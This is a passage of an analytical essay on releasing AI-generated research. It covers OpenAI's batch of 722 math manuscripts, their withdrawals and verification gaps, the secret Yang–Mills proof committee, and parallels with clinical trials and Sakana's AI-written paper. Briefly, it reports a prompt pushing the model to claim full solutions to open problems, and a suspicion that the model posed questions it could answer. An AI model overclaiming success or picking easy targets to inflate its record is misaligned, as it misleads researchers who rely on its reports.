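On formalisation, AGMAI recommends releasing an unchecked proof, labelled as such, rather than waiting indefinitely for a checked one. This seems sensible for results that people mainly want to study, although someone who plans to build on a theorem soon may prefer to wait.

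### How the Leiden Declaration differs

Mathematicians had addressed some of the same problems four months earlier in the Leiden Declaration, published on 2 June 2026. It grew out of a conference of about 60 people in September 2025, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration objects to announcing results by press release and asks authors to include a section on the tools and computing they used. It also asks them to say in the paper if they cannot trace where an idea came from. OpenAI could have followed this advice in August, when it described a technique as new although Steven Miller had already used it.

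The declaration also advises mathematical societies on setting standards for automated results. These standards might require a human description of the main arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before a paper goes to a journal.

The two documents disagree about papers that nobody understands. Under the Leiden Declaration, human authors alone are responsible for a paper's correctness, so there is no obvious place for a proof that no human can vouch for. AGMAI accepts that companies will release such proofs and tries to make them less of a burden. The Leiden rule is better for journals, whose readers expect somebody to take responsibility for each paper. But applying it to every kind of release would keep many correct theorems hidden until a specialist had time to study them, which AGMAI's approach avoids.

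### The release of 6 October

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, in 372 families, a week after AGMAI's recommendations. It had posed about 4,000 problems and, according to International Business Times, published the results it judged significant enough. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that nearly every one came from a single agent answering a single prompt, while the Navier–Stokes proof took a large swarm of agents.

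One remarkable claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Clay problems, implies that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of this for real parts greater than 7/8. Mathematicians previously knew only of a zero-free region that keeps narrowing as the imaginary part grows. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain computing problems.

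A third result is about multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with n rows. The number of steps in the best previous method grows roughly as n to the power 2.37, and the new method reduces the exponent to 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, the smaller exponent would cut the work by a factor of about three (10,000 to the power 0.12), but this ignores fixed overheads, which can be enormous. According to a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. The label should mention this, because many readers will otherwise expect faster computers.

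Reports of how many results OpenAI had formalised differ:

- An Economist article in Hindustan Times counted 127 solved problems with formal proofs, which is 34% of 372.
- A few days later Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 main results.
- Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave a figure of about 42% of the main results in late November.
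- A company representative told the website Retraction Watch that about half of the results had come out without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

The second and third figures probably both count one main result per manuscript, since 300 is 42% of 722. The Economist counted problems instead. By any of these measures, between half and two-thirds of the release had no complete computer check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that the ten results OpenAI published in August filled 249 pages and that each came with a formal proof.

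OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that unformalised ones might contain errors. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten problems but withheld the model's name, the prompts and the list of failures.

One line of the prompt seems to have become public. Thezvi quotes an instruction to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem is "open". Such an instruction discourages a model from admitting failure, as the prompts in First Proof did, so readers would have good reason to want to see the rest of the prompt.

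### Withdrawals and hidden errors

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after the release. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI added a note to each explaining the gap. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation.

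Sources disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI could probably have run the audit before publishing if it caught the error within a day. If outside experts caught it, the open release gave them the chance to do so, as its supporters had hoped.

The three withdrawn papers make up 0.4% of the batch, and the 14 revised papers bring the total to 2.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because people can report only the errors they have found. Early withdrawals therefore give a minimum for the number of faulty papers. Suppose that in the first day people had examined a tenth of the faulty papers and noticed the fault in half of those. They would have found 5%, and three withdrawals would suggest about 60 faulty papers in total. The withdrawal count also excludes any paper whose proof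 the company can repair, even if the published version was wrong.

Infobae still reported three withdrawals on 29 November, which is somewhat reassuring, although most of its information dated from October. Thezvi argued early on that the model's checking must be good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake. This is a fair argument for the famous results, which many people will read, but a weaker one for an obscure lemma that perhaps five people in the world can follow. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

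Two teams could estimate the number of hidden errors by checking the same papers separately. Suppose one team finds 12 faulty papers and the other finds 10, with 4 papers found by both. The second team found a third of the first team's faulty papers (4 of 12), so its 10 are probably about a third of the total. That suggests there are about 30 faulty papers, of which the teams have found 18 (12 + 10 − 4) and missed 12. But if both teams mostly catch the same obvious mistakes, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

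### How well OpenAI followed the advice

OpenAI said that it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations in planning the release. The table compares the two.

| AGMAI's advice | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Plans to continue | No |
| Release results as soon as possible | Released them within six weeks of starting to train the model | Yes |
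| Find and cite related work | Better citations in some papers; promises further improvement | Partly |
| Write each proof as a readable paper | Uneven; experts could not follow some papers | Partly |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations | Not yet |
| Don't use results as marketing | Its chief executive announced "a new era of discovery" | Doubtful |
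| Give the model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Reasoning for ten problems and an average computing figure; no model name or prompts | Mostly not |
| Formalise proofs or state how far formalisation has got | Formalised about 42% of main results and warned about the rest | Partly |
| List the results; explain choices and failures | A list of abstracts and a total of about 4,000 problems; no list of failures | Partly |
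| Fund human understanding through existing non-profits | Promised workshops, then joined a $15 million programme that the Simons Foundation will run | Yes, if the money is enough |

OpenAI did much of the work of formalising hundreds of proofs but did not publish the model's name, which would have been far easier. If one prompt produced nearly all the results, OpenAI could have printed it in a few lines. Lack of effort therefore does not explain these omissions well. OpenAI may have wanted to protect commercial secrets, which is understandable, but it could have said which items it was withholding for that reason.

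Some of the gaps may close. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI is exploring repositories that the mathematical community would host and promises better citations and explanations in future releases. It has also said it will withdraw manuscripts it cannot fix.

### Whether OpenAI should have released everything at once

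OpenAI said it aimed to "enable further progress in mathematics", and many mathematicians were delighted. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers, said of the zeta-function result that "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", as reported by Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the advance in matrix multiplication to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by more than half a metre. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release mattered more than the Navier–Stokes proof.

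The best argument for releasing a proof quickly is that other researchers may be spending years on the same problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. If OpenAI had kept its proof of the conjecture secret, she might still be working on one.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the whole exercise. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it said in a statement quoted by The Indian Express. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Better labels would not address this objection, which would apply even if every paper were correct and well written.

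Other critics objected to the volume and the writing. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, at about 40 pages, overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of Melissa Lee's could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before. OpenAI honestly describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not finished articles, but this leaves other people to finish them.

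Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the results, and its response described at least one of the best-known as "a serious hallucination". This is poor evidence against the proof, since a weaker model may fail to follow it, but it suggests that a reader without access to a specialist can't settle the matter by asking a chatbot.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have kept the three withdrawn papers out of the first batch and given readers a shorter initial list. People working on the remaining problems would have had to wait, but theorems are seldom urgent, so a delay of some weeks seems acceptable, provided that OpenAI set a date for releasing the rest. Some people who had attended earlier meetings recalled OpenAI indicating that it would not release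 everything at once, but a spokesperson said the company was "not aware" of any such promise.

AGMAI has not endorsed the findings. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group called the release the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the results and fit them into existing mathematics.

### Why failures matter

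Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, and regards this as a normal part of open science. To see why with invented numbers, suppose a model produces 300 correct proofs and always claims success, and the laboratory's check passes 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones.

| Problems tried | Correct proofs that pass | Wrong proofs that pass | Published proofs that are correct |
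|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 285 | 5 | 98% |
| 4,000 | 285 | 185 | 61% |

In both cases the model has solved the same 300 problems and the check is equally good, but in the second case far more wrong proofs could pass it. A reader who sees only the published proofs cannot tell which case applies. The number of failures hardly affects how much to trust a proof if Lean has checked it and someone has confirmed that the statement is the right one. Failures therefore matter most for the half or more of OpenAI's results that lacked a full formal proof.

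The total of 4,000 is some help, but dividing 372 by it, which gives 9%, does not produce a success rate, because OpenAI left out results it considered insignificant and a family can contain answers to several questions. Some mathematicians also told Scientific American that they suspected the model was posing its own problems, because certain questions were so specific, or went so much against what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If so, the model may have favoured questions it could answer, and its score would be a weaker measure of its ability to solve problems that people care about. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point. The batch also includes well-known problems. Thezvi cites a count in which 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics are among those solved.

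A list of the problems a model failed to solve would help a student choosing a thesis topic. Failure after a few hours of computing is only weak evidence that a problem is hard, so the list should include how long the model spent on each one. OpenAI would not have to publish thousands of broken proofs, which would only add to the reading. It has been more open on a small scale. In February, it published its attempts at all ten First Proof problems, and readers could see that about half were wrong.

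### Releasing a narrower claim

A laboratory with mixed evidence can also release a weaker claim. A weaker claim is at least as likely to be true as any claim that implies it, so it may pass the release threshold when the stronger one does not. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 60% chance that the two drugs together double the risk of kidney failure everywhere, and a 90% chance that they do so in the hospitals it studied. If the threshold is 67%, it should release only the claim about those hospitals. The threshold for the narrower claim may also differ, since both kinds of mistake would affect fewer patients.

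*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) describes a claim as a hypothesis together with its strength, its boundary (the conditions or population it covers) and its modal status, such as whether the author presents it as a fact or a possibility. If the evidence is too weak for the claim, researchers can collect more evidence or change one of these features. Li calls the usual failure "claim drift", in which a modest claim that the evidence supports gradually becomes bolder than the evidence justifies.

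Li also proposes that researchers state two things: the claim that the evidence supports, and the stronger "paired non-claim" that it does not. Applied to three of the findings discussed so far, this might give:

| Tempting claim | Claim the evidence supports | Paired non-claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two drugs together cause kidney failure | In one group of hospitals, patients on both drugs had twice the rate of kidney failure | We have not shown that the drugs were the cause, or that other hospitals will see the same |
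| Fluids can spin infinitely fast | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down under a smooth outside force | We have not shown this for a fluid with no outside force, or for any real fluid |
| Claude has found a new gene editor | Claude has found CRISPR-like repeats beside two genes in viruses | We do not know what the system does |

The non-claim is useful because it addresses the inference readers are most likely to make. An ordinary caveat, such as "more research is needed", fits every paper, so readers learn nothing from it. Newspapers can cut even a good non-claim when they shorten the announcement, so it belongs in the title or the first paragraph. Li's paper is a conceptual framework and does not test whether readers of paired claims understand findings better, though such an experiment would be easy to run.

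A laboratory can narrow a claim too far. It could protect itself by saying only that the two drugs "may be associated with changes in kidney function". That is almost certainly true, but it doesn't help a doctor. The laboratory should release the strongest claim that passes the threshold.

Laboratories can also narrow a claim after publication. When OpenAI revised its 14 manuscripts, it changed some of their statements and hypotheses. Adding a hypothesis to a theorem makes it apply to fewer cases, which is often sufficient to repair a gap in the proof.

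### Rules at repositories and journals

Repositories and journals have mostly made rules about careless papers. According to The Decoder, arXiv, the preprint server most mathematicians use, now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked output from a language model, including invented references. The Leiden Declaration notes that many journals and publishers have guidelines on disclosing the use of AI. The open-source program CiteAudit can help enforce such rules by checking citations automatically, but a tool that looks for invented references will not detect a missing one, like the 2016 paper that OpenAI failed to cite.

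These rules do not suit a batch of manuscripts whose publisher admits that nobody has checked all of them. Under arXiv's rule, an author who posted one of OpenAI's unformalised proofs without reading it would risk a ban. The rule protects readers but makes it harder to follow AGMAI's advice to use a scholarly repository.

A separate repository for AI-generated results could solve this problem. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss AI's effect on research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) lists such repositories among the useful new ways to share mathematics. The report still expects a paper's authors to collectively understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if there is a formal proof or AI has checked the work. It also recommends giving academic credit to people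 who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. Raw results could go into the repository with a verification status, and become ordinary papers once somebody understood them.

AGMAI's recommendation on formalisation includes something close to a certificate for such a repository. The company would supply a "challenge file", which states the theorem in Lean without its proof. A program called comparator would check that the company's code proves exactly that statement and uses no unapproved assumptions. To find out what the computer had verified, a reader would only need to read the challenge file and the definitions it uses, which could be a page or two instead of thousands of lines.

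The group also suggests adding machine-readable data that links the statements in the written paper to their formal versions. With these links, a reader of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper could have compared Lemma 8.6 directly with its Lean counterpart and seen the mismatch that Anders Hansen's group had to find for itself. The certificate would cover only correctness and whether the written and formal statements match. A person would still have to judge whether the theorem was new and whether the announcement described it fairly.

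## Withholding a result until it has been checked

A laboratory that does not trust labels to work can release nothing until somebody has checked the finding. It can keep the finding's existence secret, or it can announce the claim and withhold the evidence. People defend both choices as caution, but that defence is much stronger for secrecy.

OpenAI kept silent about the unit-distance proof while nine mathematicians checked it in May 2026. If they had found a fatal error, the flawed proof would have misled hardly anyone. But once a laboratory announces a claim, people start to believe it and act on it. Withholding the evidence at that point protects only those who would have built on the argument itself, and it stops outsiders from showing that the claim is wrong.

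Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a false claim would do 10 units of harm in a month, 8 through people who believe the headline and 2 through people who use the faulty argument. A month of checking would catch the error. If the claim is true, making other researchers wait a month for the argument costs 1 unit. With p as the probability that the claim is true, the expected losses are:

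- release everything now: 10(1 − p)
- check in silence, then release: p
- announce now and release the evidence after the check: 8(1 − p) + p

At p = 0.9 these come to 1.0, 0.9 and 1.7. Announcing and holding is worse than silence whenever p is below 1. It is better than immediate release only when p is below 2/3, and a laboratory that unsure of a result should not announce it.

One drawback of silence, not counted in these sums, is that nobody can demand the release of a finding they have never heard of, so a laboratory can withhold it indefinitely. Announcing the finding at least creates pressure to publish it, as happened with OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory.

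### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory generalises Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Physicists use its quantum version to describe the forces between subatomic particles, and the predictions match experiments extremely well. Mathematicians still wanted a proof that the theory "exists", meaning that it is a consistent mathematical object.

*Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*, by the physicist Michael Douglas (2004), defines the problem as proving that, for every "compact simple gauge group", quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four-dimensional spacetime and has a mass gap. A gauge group is a choice of symmetry, and each choice gives a different version of the theory. A mass gap means that the lightest particle has a mass above some fixed positive amount.

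The first four dates below come from OpenAI's announcement, and the rest come from the committee that held the proof and from press reports.

| Date (2026) | Event | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | OpenAI's models finish a proof in words that Yang–Mills theory exists | Nothing |
| 18 September | They finish one for quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks | Nothing |
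| 16 October | They finish the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof | Nothing |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the results and leaves their release to five physicists | The announcement |
| 3 November | The physicists hope to release the Lean proof "next week" | The announcement and the physicists' statements |
| 10 November | They declare themselves satisfied with the Lean proof and release it | About a million lines of code and an assessment |
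| 25 November | They release everything else they hold | The 1,147-page text and the remaining material |

OpenAI said nothing about the proof for the first 47 days. It later explained that it had waited for the Lean version because the work was so long and complex. That is a good reason to stay silent, but the delay may have wasted other people's time. Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Tristan Buckmaster on the Euler equations, and Ethan Sussman were also trying to construct Yang–Mills theory, and were posting their drafts in public.

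OpenAI then announced the claim before anyone outside could read the evidence. It gave the material to a "shepherding committee" chaired by David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara. The other members were Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. KITP introduced the committee's first statement, *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, by describing the task as interpreting an AI result that included "proving the existence" of the theory. But the committee said it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof, according to Hindustan Times.

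Three days after the announcement, mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London, where many complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. In *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, Lausson (2026) described the committee as under pressure from mathematicians when it promised to publish soon. The committee planned to release only the Lean version at first and the 1,147 pages later.

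On the same day, OpenAI had shown with its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that experts can explain a result without keeping it secret. Engadget reports that the group explaining the disproof included the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis. They could presumably have checked a result in private as ably as the physicists.

### What the committee checked

In their second statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the Lean definitions and theorem agreed with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the proof in words. They attached a list of their rules and procedures and promised a full day's notice of any release, which they gave on 9 November by announcing that the code would appear the next day.

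The committee's first check was worth making because it found that OpenAI's initial formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A proof can construct a quantum theory that meets a list of general conditions without constructing the intended one. For example, it might construct, in a complicated way, a "free" theory in which particles exert no force on each other. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

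It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on. Mint reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who wrote the official problem description with Jaffe, thought that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

The committee members wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page text. This limits what their approval covers, but it does not undermine their approval of the Lean theorem, whose proof a computer had checked.

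The approval also covered only part of what OpenAI had announced. The company had claimed proofs for QCD and for "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity. It had described pure Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of this work. On 10 November the committee approved the subproblem but released nothing about the larger claims. Lausson (2026) noted in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that part of the proof was still missing, and Mint reported that the committee had given no reason for keeping the long text secret.

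### The committee's defence

The committee defended itself on 25 November in a fourth statement with the same title as the second. There, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted that there were good arguments on both sides and that they had made a judgement call. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI brought them an important claim that they had neither expected nor asked for.
2. Anyone who receives such a claim has a responsibility to check it carefully before distributing it.
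3. They should act on a policy that they could apply to anyone, not only to OpenAI.
4. Their check found real faults, in the formal theorem and in the credits, so checking before release is valuable.
5. A brief hold is already accepted practice, since arXiv keeps submissions for a few days while its moderators examine them.
6. A group like theirs should therefore hold material for a short, fixed period, then release it with an account of what it does and does not establish.

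The second premise is reasonable for a claim that nobody else has heard. A scientist who receives an astonishing manuscript from a stranger should read it before sending it to her colleagues. But OpenAI had already given this claim to the world's newspapers, so the committee could delay only the evidence. OpenAI could presumably also have published the text itself. Because it left the decision to the committee, it got the publicity while others were blamed for the secrecy.

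The third premise sounds fair, but the committee had unusual power over OpenAI's material. It has offered to review other people's work on Yang–Mills theory and has received several submissions, but the people who submitted them keep their work and can publish it whenever they like.

The discoveries in the fourth premise are good evidence that somebody should check the theorem, but weaker evidence that the check should come before release, because the committee could have written its stronger tests while other people read the code. A private check is better only if readers would have done much harm in the meantime with a theorem that was slightly too weak. That seems unlikely, since they already knew from the headline that the theory exists.

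The comparison with arXiv is the least convincing part. Its moderators mainly check whether a paper suits the site and is in the right category, and they do not referee its proofs. They also hold back the title and abstract along with the paper. One critic pointed out that the committee had done something more like posting an extraordinary title and abstract while withholding the PDF. The committee had already answered a different objection, about the length of the delay, by saying that its questions were harder than arXiv's. It released the code after 15 days and the text after 30.

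At the end of its statement, the committee made its most important concession, that a group which applies a policy of delay should not also set it. It proposed an open discussion among physicists, preferably under a professional society, and said it would not delay anything until that had taken place. It released the remaining material as it had received it, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about. In practice, it had adopted its critics' preferred approach of releasing material with a label.

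### AGMAI and Woit

AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, had called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details, in line with its September recommendations. This was awkward for Jaffe and Witten, who wrote the official problem description together, because Jaffe sat on the committee that was holding the proof and Witten is a member of AGMAI.

Peter Woit of Columbia University, who wrote *Getting Access*, objected more strongly. He mainly complained that a month of secrecy let OpenAI's claims stand while the people best able to dispute them had nothing to examine. He called the affair a publicity stunt and thought the committee should disband. He also doubted that it had the right members, because he regarded only Jaffe as an expert on rigorous constructions of quantum field theories.

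Woit also argued that it made no sense to keep the 1,147 pages secret after 10 November. Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to work on it and publishing their own explanations. OpenAI had said that group members would get the credit for explanatory papers they wrote, so the committee had something to gain from studying the text first. Nothing suggests that this was its motive, but a rule for holding evidence should not give the holders such an advantage.

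Some of Woit's other concerns are based on less evidence. He said he had heard that a small group of theorists was seeking preferred access to the companies' best models, but he did not say that the committee's members belonged to the group.

### What the proof established

Woit also thinks OpenAI misdescribed its result. The company said that proving the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory is part of the prize problem. Woit quotes the official description of the problem, in which Jaffe and Witten "specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part. They make an exception if other techniques also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms (the standard conditions for a quantum field theory).

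A compactness argument can prove that a limit exists without revealing much about it. To construct the theory, mathematicians replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points, where the calculations make sense, and then shrink the spacing. The compactness argument shows that the results stay within bounds, so some selection of them must approach a limit.

The numbers 0.9, −0.9, 0.99, −0.99, 0.999, −0.999 and so on all lie between −1 and 1, which guarantees that some selection of them approaches a limit. The positive ones approach 1 and the negative ones approach −1. Someone who knew only that the numbers lie between −1 and 1 could not tell that there are two such limits, or what they are.

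According to Woit, OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind, and the company has not separately established a mass gap or anything comparable. *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, an article in Head Topics, gives him some support. It reports that the accompanying paper acknowledges proving neither a mass gap nor a unique infinite-volume limit (the limit as the region of spacetime grows without end). The headline is stronger than the article, though. Vishnu Jejjala, one of the South African physicists quoted, said the proof offered certainty without clarity, which falls short of a rejection.

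Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". He also thought it was unlikely to change how physicists work and guessed that a proof of the mass gap was "pretty far off". His view is consistent with Woit's reading, because a result can be an important step without meeting the terms of a prize.

The disagreement therefore depends on the exception. The committee's stronger tests concern properties of the theory, and they satisfied Jaffe, who helped write the exclusion. But they were meant to establish that the theory is Yang–Mills theory, and the committee's statement of 25 November does not mention the exclusion. Woit seems to have a good case on the wording unless somebody can list the properties that OpenAI proved and explain why they are enough. His view that the result contains few new ideas is a separate judgement, and Witten's opinion on that deserves at least as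 much weight as Woit's.

### Whether earlier release would have helped

Woit's posts are the best evidence on this point. On 26 October he had only the announcement, and he guessed, probably wrongly, that OpenAI might have proved existence only for a small, finite region. The day after the committee released the code, he identified the excluded kind of existence and quoted the sentence that excludes it. If OpenAI had published the theorem on 26 October, he could probably have raised the right objection about two weeks sooner.

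Critics could also publicly doubt the claim about the Standard Model, but for a month they could not confirm their doubts. On 11 November Woit suspected that OpenAI had only a theory based on a symmetry called SU(5), without a Higgs field, which is the part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass. If he is right, the most exciting phrase in the announcement was also its least accurate. He could confirm his suspicion only after 25 November, when he found no Higgs field in the text and nothing about how the larger symmetry would break down into the forces that physicists observe.

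Open release does not guarantee that people will find faults quickly. According to its history, *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, the public collection of formal problem statements, had a locality condition the wrong way round in its Yang–Mills version until a review corrected it in September. Anyone could have pointed this out earlier. Anders Hansen's group took four weeks to publish the mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code. The committee found the weakness in the Yang–Mills theorem in about two weeks, though its question was narrower.

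However, a laboratory can share a result with both an expert committee and the public. OpenAI could have published the formal theorem and its definitions on 26 October, even if it held back the long text for a while. This would have given people what they needed to judge the headline without reading the thousand pages.

### Secrecy in clinical trials

Medical researchers have used a much stricter form of withholding for decades. In a large trial, a monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results every few months. The patients, their doctors and the people running the trial do not see these results. The committee recommends stopping the trial only if the results cross a boundary the researchers chose beforehand, or if another serious problem appears, such as an unexpected side effect.

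Drug trials keep their early results secret for two reasons. The first is that they often look impressive by chance. The second is that if doctors heard a new drug was ahead, many would refuse to give their patients a placebo, and no one could find out whether the drug was really better. The second reason doesn't apply to mathematics, because publishing a proof doesn't affect whether it is correct.

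The boundary is necessary because each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo in two equal groups, and the committee looks at the data after 100, 200, 300 and 400 deaths. If the drug does nothing and the committee applies the usual 5% significance threshold each time, it has about a 13% chance of wrongly declaring a difference at some point.

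The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979. At look number k out of K, the difference between the groups must be at least

C × √(K/k) standard deviations.

The constant C keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. For four looks it is 2.024.

| Deaths so far | Required difference | Chance of this at that look if the drug does nothing | Smallest split that qualifies |
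|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.05σ | 0.005% | 71 to 29 |
| 200 | 2.86σ | 0.4% | 121 to 79 |
| 300 | 2.34σ | 1.9% | 171 to 129 |
| 400 | 2.02σ | 4.3% | 221 to 179 |

The pattern in the last column is that every look requires the same lead. If the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, and the typical chance difference between the groups after n deaths is √n. The first look therefore requires a lead of 4.05 × √100, or 40.5 deaths, and the last requires 2.024 × √400, which is also 40.5. That lead is very large among 100 deaths but moderate among 400, so a trial will seldom stop early by mistake, and the final standard is only slightly stricter than the usual 1.96σ.

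The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial used this rule to compare the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. Its committee planned to look at the data seven times. At the second look, in 1979, the drug was ahead by 2.24σ, which met the usual standard of 1.96σ but fell short of the rule's boundary of 3.86σ. The drug's lead also exceeded 1.96σ at each of the next three looks, and the committee said nothing in public. At the sixth, in October 1981, the lead was 2.82σ, above the boundary, which had fallen to 2.23σ. The trial stopped nine months early and the researchers published the results. About 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on the placebo.

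This secrecy did harm, since some patients on the placebo died during two years in which the committee had grounds to suspect that the drug worked. People accept such harm because the researchers state the reason and the boundary before anyone knows which treatment will work better. The trial's existence may also be public in the meantime, but nobody announces that one treatment has worked better and promises the figures later.

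### A paper that its makers agreed to withdraw

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, also made its decision beforehand, but in a different way. In 2025 it arranged with the organisers of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, to test whether a paper written entirely by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, could pass peer review. The reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. Sakana's staff had chosen those three from a larger number the system had written.

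One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, above the usual level for acceptance. It reported a negative result about a method for training neural networks. Sakana withdrew it before publication, as it had agreed to do regardless of the reviewers' decision. The company's reason was that researchers had not yet settled whether papers by AI systems belong in the same proceedings as papers by people.

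Sakana announced the experiment in March 2025 and published all three papers along with its own criticisms of them, including a mistaken citation for a well-known type of neural network. It also acknowledged that workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference, and that none of the three met Sakana's own standard for the main conference. The company wanted the publicity, but readers who saw the headline could also read the accepted paper and the two that failed review.

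The advance agreement mattered because the company had a strong incentive to change its mind. Once a paper had done well, the company could easily have found reasons to leave it in the proceedings.

### When withholding is defensible

The trials and the Sakana experiment had several things in common that the Yang–Mills case mostly lacked.

| Case | Stated reason | Test | Deadline | Independence | No publicity meanwhile |
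|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack trial | Early leads can be chance, and news of them would spoil the trial | The O'Brien–Fleming boundary | The last planned look | A committee separate from the people running the trial | Yes |
| Sakana's paper | No agreed rules for AI-written papers | Peer review, with withdrawal whatever the result | Before publication of the workshop papers | Outside organisers and reviewers | Yes, until the reviews were in |
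| OpenAI, 9 September to 26 October | Waiting for the Lean version | Whether the Lean code compiled | None known | None | Yes, for this result |
| The committee, 26 October to 10 November | A duty to check before distributing | Whether the theorem matched the problem | None at first, then "hopefully next week" | OpenAI convened it; members could earn credit for explaining the proof | No |
| The 1,147 pages, 10 to 25 November | None, according to Mint | Unclear | None | As above | No |

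The test should be specific enough that a result can clearly pass or fail it. If the test is whether reviewers are "convinced that it is correct", five careful people could remain unconvinced by a 1,147-page text for years. A better test is whether the formal theorem implies the official existence statement, because that question has a definite answer. The committee had something close to this test for the Lean code, which may be why it finished that part so quickly.

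A deadline is necessary even with a good test, because a reviewer can always find one more thing to check. At the deadline, the laboratory should release the evidence with a label listing what remains unchecked, as the committee eventually did.

The review could easily have been more independent. A professional society could have chosen the reviewers and set the period, as the committee later recommended, and OpenAI could have agreed to accept the society's decision.

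The condition on publicity will be the hardest for a company to accept, because a rival may announce first. But a company can protect its priority without an announcement if it encrypts the proof and posts the file with a date, as the organisers of First Proof did with their solutions, then releases the key later. OpenAI could have done this on 16 October and given the material privately to the five physicists with a deadline of 10 November. Outsiders would still have received the Lean code on the same day, but without two weeks of headlines they could not check.

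## Findings that could do harm if they are true

The laboratory needs a different formula for a method of breaking into hospital computers than for the Yang–Mills proof. Each successful check is stronger evidence that the method could do harm, so it is a reason for more caution rather than a reason for release, as it was with the proof.

### When the truth is the danger

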